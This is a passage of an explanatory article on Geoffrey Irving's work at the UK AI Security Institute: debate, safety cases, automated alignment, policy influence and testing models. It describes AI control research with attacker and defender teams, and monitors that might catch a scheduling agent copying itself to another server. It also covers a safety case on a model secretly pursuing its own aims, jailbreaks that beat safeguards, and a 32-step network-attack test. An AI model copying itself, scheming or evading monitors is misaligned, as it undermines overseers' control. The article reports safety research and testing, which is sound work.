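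Buhl and colleagues judged that their argument was "not strong with current techniques", but they found the exercise useful because it turned a general worry into a list of research problems. That list became the basis for the alignment part of AISI's research agenda.

### Evidence since the sketch

Earlier experiments on debate had mixed results. According to Buhl and colleagues, debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but experiments with little or no such gap had not shown the same improvement. The second kind of experiment matters more because a superhuman debater's advantage would come largely from thinking better.

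Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that models become less accurate as they argue back and forth, and the exchange breaks down after a few turns, whereas people can debate for hours. He expected a superintelligent model not to have this problem, so he thought current experiments could miss problems that would appear later. He also said there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments. The prover-estimator rules avoid them in theory, but only when Alice's arguments are stable.

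Newer work also covers the judge's role. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes a set-up in which a language model writes debaters' turns from two plans, one fixing the evidence and conclusion and the other controlling the style. If style alone can sway a judge, training will reward it. The sketch had already listed good human judgement among its hardest requirements. Interest in debate has also spread to other governments. The Australian AI Safety Institute collaborated on *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026).

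Safety cases have also run into difficulties, even the easier kind. Google DeepMind published one arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on it. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) found that the main claim was too vague and that the tests gave only weak support for conclusions about real use. They praised DeepMind for publishing the case and thought the gaps reflected the state of the whole field.

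Many researchers hope that AI agents will do most of the remaining alignment work, with each generation helping to show that the next is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which Irving co-wrote at AISI, argues that this plan could go badly wrong even if no agent tried to sabotage it. Much of alignment research consists of what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much stronger one.

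Human researchers make mistakes on such tasks too, but the paper gives reasons to expect the agents' mistakes to be harder to spot. Training rewards work that reviewers approve of, so the surviving errors tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents may also make kinds of mistakes that no person would make, or produce more work than people can check carefully. Later experiments expose earlier errors in most sciences, but the first sign of an error in alignment might be a dangerous model already in use.

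Combining the results is difficult even if each one is sound. Suppose ten studies all suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if they all rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and would all miss the danger if it is false, that chance is at least 5%. Agents with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions.

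Debate does not yet solve this. It breaks a claim into steps that follow logically from one another, while an overall safety assessment has to combine many uncertain and related pieces of evidence. Some of the smaller questions would also need difficult human judgement. Bowkis and colleagues showed how the plan could fail but did not measure how often such errors would slip through. To measure this, they proposed having one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them.

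Irving still plans to automate a great deal of research at Resolution, starting with theory. He told 80,000 Hours that theory may be easier to automate than experiments because a computer can check a proof. People would still have to decide whether the proof's assumptions, such as stability, hold for the AI system being assessed.

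## What Irving could and could not do from inside government

Irving spent a shrinking share of his time at AISI on safety cases and debate. In *Reflections on AISI*, he estimated that at first about 80% of his technical advice concerned safety cases, and the other 20% covered everything from statistics to forecasts of AI progress. By the end, 20% concerned alignment and 80% was broad advice to most of AISI's research teams, mainly on catastrophic risks.

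He and his colleagues had set up a Safety Case Team soon after he arrived, but later split it into several teams because different risks called for different work. AI companies already agree on many details of how someone might misuse a model to make a biological weapon, and they already use safeguards against it, so AISI can attack those safeguards and report which ones fail. Loss of control is harder to study this way. When AISI began its research on control, meaning ways to limit the damage a misaligned model could do, no company had defences to attack, so AISI's researchers had to simulate them, with one team defending and another attacking. By May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both deployed monitors that review a model's actions after the fact. In the hospital, such a monitor might flag that the scheduling agent had tried to copy itself to another server. Irving called alignment "subtler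 still".

AISI's staffing probably also led him to advise broadly. He told 80,000 Hours that AISI easily hired strong junior researchers, but that they sometimes needed guidance from someone more experienced. In an early 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, he said his job was mostly meetings and advising on research. AISI then had about 250 people, close to 100 of them technical staff. He had found it less bureaucratic than DeepMind when he joined, and thought it had become only a little more bureaucratic as it grew.

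### Three channels of influence

Irving told 80,000 Hours that AISI had given him three things he lacked at OpenAI and DeepMind: contact with national security experts, closeness to policy, and other governments that would listen to him.

He valued the security contacts because some of the information needed to judge a risk comes only from that world. There is plenty of outside evidence of these contacts. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes staff who came from intelligence agencies and joint work with those agencies on emerging threats. Evidence that the contacts changed a decision is much harder to find. Irving told The Cognitive Revolution that security officials usually accepted that the risks were real but had many others that were "on fire right now", and he declined to go into detail. He has also told readers that much of AISI's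 influence happens behind the scenes, which may well be true, though outsiders have only his word for it.

Irving first contributed to policy within days of his arrival, when he advised on the wording of the Seoul Commitments, the voluntary safety promises that AI companies made around the international summit of May 2024. His task was to make sure the technical details were right. Irving is the only source for this, and he did not say which words he changed. He said on the podcast that companies later cooperated with AISI partly because they had made such commitments and partly because they learned useful things from its tests.

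A better documented case of influence on policy dates from after Irving left. In a letter dated 29 November 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI's abilities might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham read two passages aloud to a committee of MPs the next day, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) that AISI also told him current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems.

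Burnham called for international agreement on four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. He attributed his intervention to AISI, the companies' own leaders and talks with other heads of government. Irving had made a similar judgement on the podcast months earlier, saying that nobody using current methods could be confident of success until afterwards. The letter was not necessarily Irving's work, but the view persisted after he left AISI.

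As evidence for the third channel, Irving told 80,000 Hours that other governments paid much more attention to METR and Apollo, independent organisations that test AI models, when AISI presented their research alongside its own than when they approached those governments directly. Again, Irving is the only source for this. Others can confirm at least the outline of an Australian example. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, met government leaders there in 2025, and Australia opened its own institute the following year. Olivia Shen of the University of Sydney, who helped to organise the visit, told The New York Times that AISI had become a template for others. The timing fits Irving's account, though Australia might have opened its institute without the visit.

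Irving advised newer institutes to do some research themselves to build technical skill, but not to test every risk, as AISI nearly does. He preferred that they pool their evidence and present it to policymakers together.

### Claude Mythos and the red team

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos but kept it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in the world's networks. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. The New York Times reported in May that AISI had recently tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI on a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The attack would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours, and the models could do it much faster.

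A long chain of steps is a demanding test because a single failure can end the attack. If a model had a 95% chance of success at each step and could not retry, it would complete all 32 steps only about 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it would complete them about 72% of the time. Small gains in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing the whole attack.

Irving wrote that the Mythos results were widely taken up in the British government, other governments and beyond. The newspaper independently confirmed part of this, reporting that security experts widely cited the findings. Most of those experts could not have tested the model themselves, so AISI's access let it provide results few others could. It is less clear what any government did differently because of them.

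AISI's effect on the companies' products is easier to trace. Its red team looks for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. The team tells the company what it has found before publishing anything. Irving said that one project with Anthropic and OpenAI, over the summer of 2025, found many more jailbreaks than a normal pre-release test would have. The project also began early enough for both companies to keep improving their defences while it was under way. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, told The New York Times that companies fix what the team reports and strengthen their systems with its help.

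The red team had got past the safeguards every time it tried. But Irving said that the safeguards in the best-defended areas, mainly biology, now took longer to break, which should put off some attackers and slow down others.

### The alignment team and its fund

AISI's alignment team focused on honesty, meaning that a model gives people accurate information and does not deceive them. Irving told The Cognitive Revolution that this was only part of alignment but the most important part for AISI, and a suitable one for a government to work on. He thought many useful problems had received hardly any attention. For example, he estimated that the total person-years of work on how models drift during very long tasks could be counted "on a couple of hands".

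The team therefore put much of its effort into bringing new people into the field through the £30 million Alignment Project. The project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. An equal split would have given each at most £37,500, roughly a year's pay for one junior researcher. The fund had to reject most of them to give anyone enough for a serious project.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, praised AISI's record but warned against overstretching its technical staff. They said it should avoid becoming a research funder, for example, and should focus on work where it adds something unique. Irving would presumably reply that hardly anyone else was paying for this research. But his own nonprofit now has a much larger grant than the whole fund, which makes AISI's money less crucial than it was.

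Resolution also took researchers from the alignment team. Irving described the new organisation as a shift from building up the field to automating research. The alignment team still existed in October 2026, when the AI Security Institute was advertising for someone to lead the team's work on the risks of AI agents. The advertisement doesn't show how many of its researchers had stayed.

When he announced his departure, Irving invited experienced researchers to "come and do my job". AISI still had an open call for research directors in October. Other senior posts had changed hands by then:

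- Adam Beaumont, the interim director, went back to the intelligence agency GCHQ. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* named his successor as Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped to set up AISI. Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer.
- Leung gave up her full-time post as chief technology officer at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).
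- Ollie Ilott, AISI's first director, had already moved on to a senior post at DSIT. He now leads a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government, as Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported.

None of these appointments filled Irving's position as chief scientist.

Critics saw the 2025 change of name, from Safety to Security, as a narrowing of AISI's remit. Beaumont's appointment later that year gave them some support. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* said the appointment appeared to cement a focus on national security. But AISI still lists alignment among its research areas. A year after the change, Irving named loss of control as one of AISI's three main catastrophic risks, alongside biological weapons and large cyber-attacks, and said that other teams were studying persuasion and people's emotional reliance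 on AI. The new name seems to have changed how ministers described AISI more than it changed the research.

### Access without legal power

AISI cannot make a company hand over a model or information about it, and it cannot block a release. The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers are not told how the leading models are trained. Even when a company cooperates, there is little time for testing before a release. Irving said that some of AISI's biology tests take too long to fit in because they involve people working in a physical laboratory with a model's help. AISI runs these experiments separately and uses them to check how far it can trust its faster tests.

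In early 2026, Irving thought the voluntary system was working "decently well". Its weakness became obvious that September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Anthropic had already withheld a model called Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model. Five months earlier, access to the first Mythos had given AISI its most prominent result.

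The White House dropped the request after 17 days, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) described the change as a softer stance on international safety work. AISI had little power of its own to bring about the change. Even a British law might not have settled the matter, because the British and US governments could make conflicting demands of a company.

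AISI's legal powers had not changed by the end of November 2026. In October, Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) reported that the government was still struggling to agree on how far AI rules should go. On 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in British rules in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), including the lack of a legal right of access to models and of a power to stop dangerous development or use. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

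Burnham relied on persuasion and money. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent testing. The Budget added £500 million for purposes that included testing frontier models and protecting public services from cyber-attacks, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He also suggested that independent experts might work inside AI companies. Members of the US Congress proposed stronger measures in late 2026, including government evaluators inside companies and a power to block dangerous models, but none had become law by early December.

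Working in government also restricted what Irving could say. When Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, asked whether Irving's doubts about current safety methods implied at least a 10% chance of disaster, Irving declined to give a number because he was a civil servant. He would not discuss exact timelines either. Within months of leaving AISI, he had publicly given both a timeline and an estimate of extinction risk. Some of this may be a real change of mind, but he may also have held similar views at AISI and kept them to himself, so his public statements are a poor guide to when his opinions changed.

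### What the move signalled

Hogarth saw the hire as evidence that a government could attract a researcher of Irving's standing, but AISI did not find it easy to repeat. Staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies to work there, according to The New York Times. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest, a choice he called "expensive" but right. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was heading for a possible $900 billion by mid-2026.

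Some staff described their time at AISI as a "tour of duty", which suggests they expected to leave. David Krueger, who had helped to set up the Taskforce, was already returning to academia when Hogarth announced Irving's appointment. Irving stayed for about two years. A government can get a lot from people who stay that long, but it has to keep replacing them, and AISI finds senior researchers the hardest to recruit.

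AISI's reputation abroad does not depend on any one of them. The newspaper called it a blueprint for other governments and named seven countries with similar bodies, including China, India and Japan. Cavanaugh and Camilleri counted ten. The Trump administration was also considering model-vetting rules with some similarities to the British approach. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, told the newspaper that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". AISI has shown that a government can employ people able to test companies' models, though companies still decide whether to submit them.
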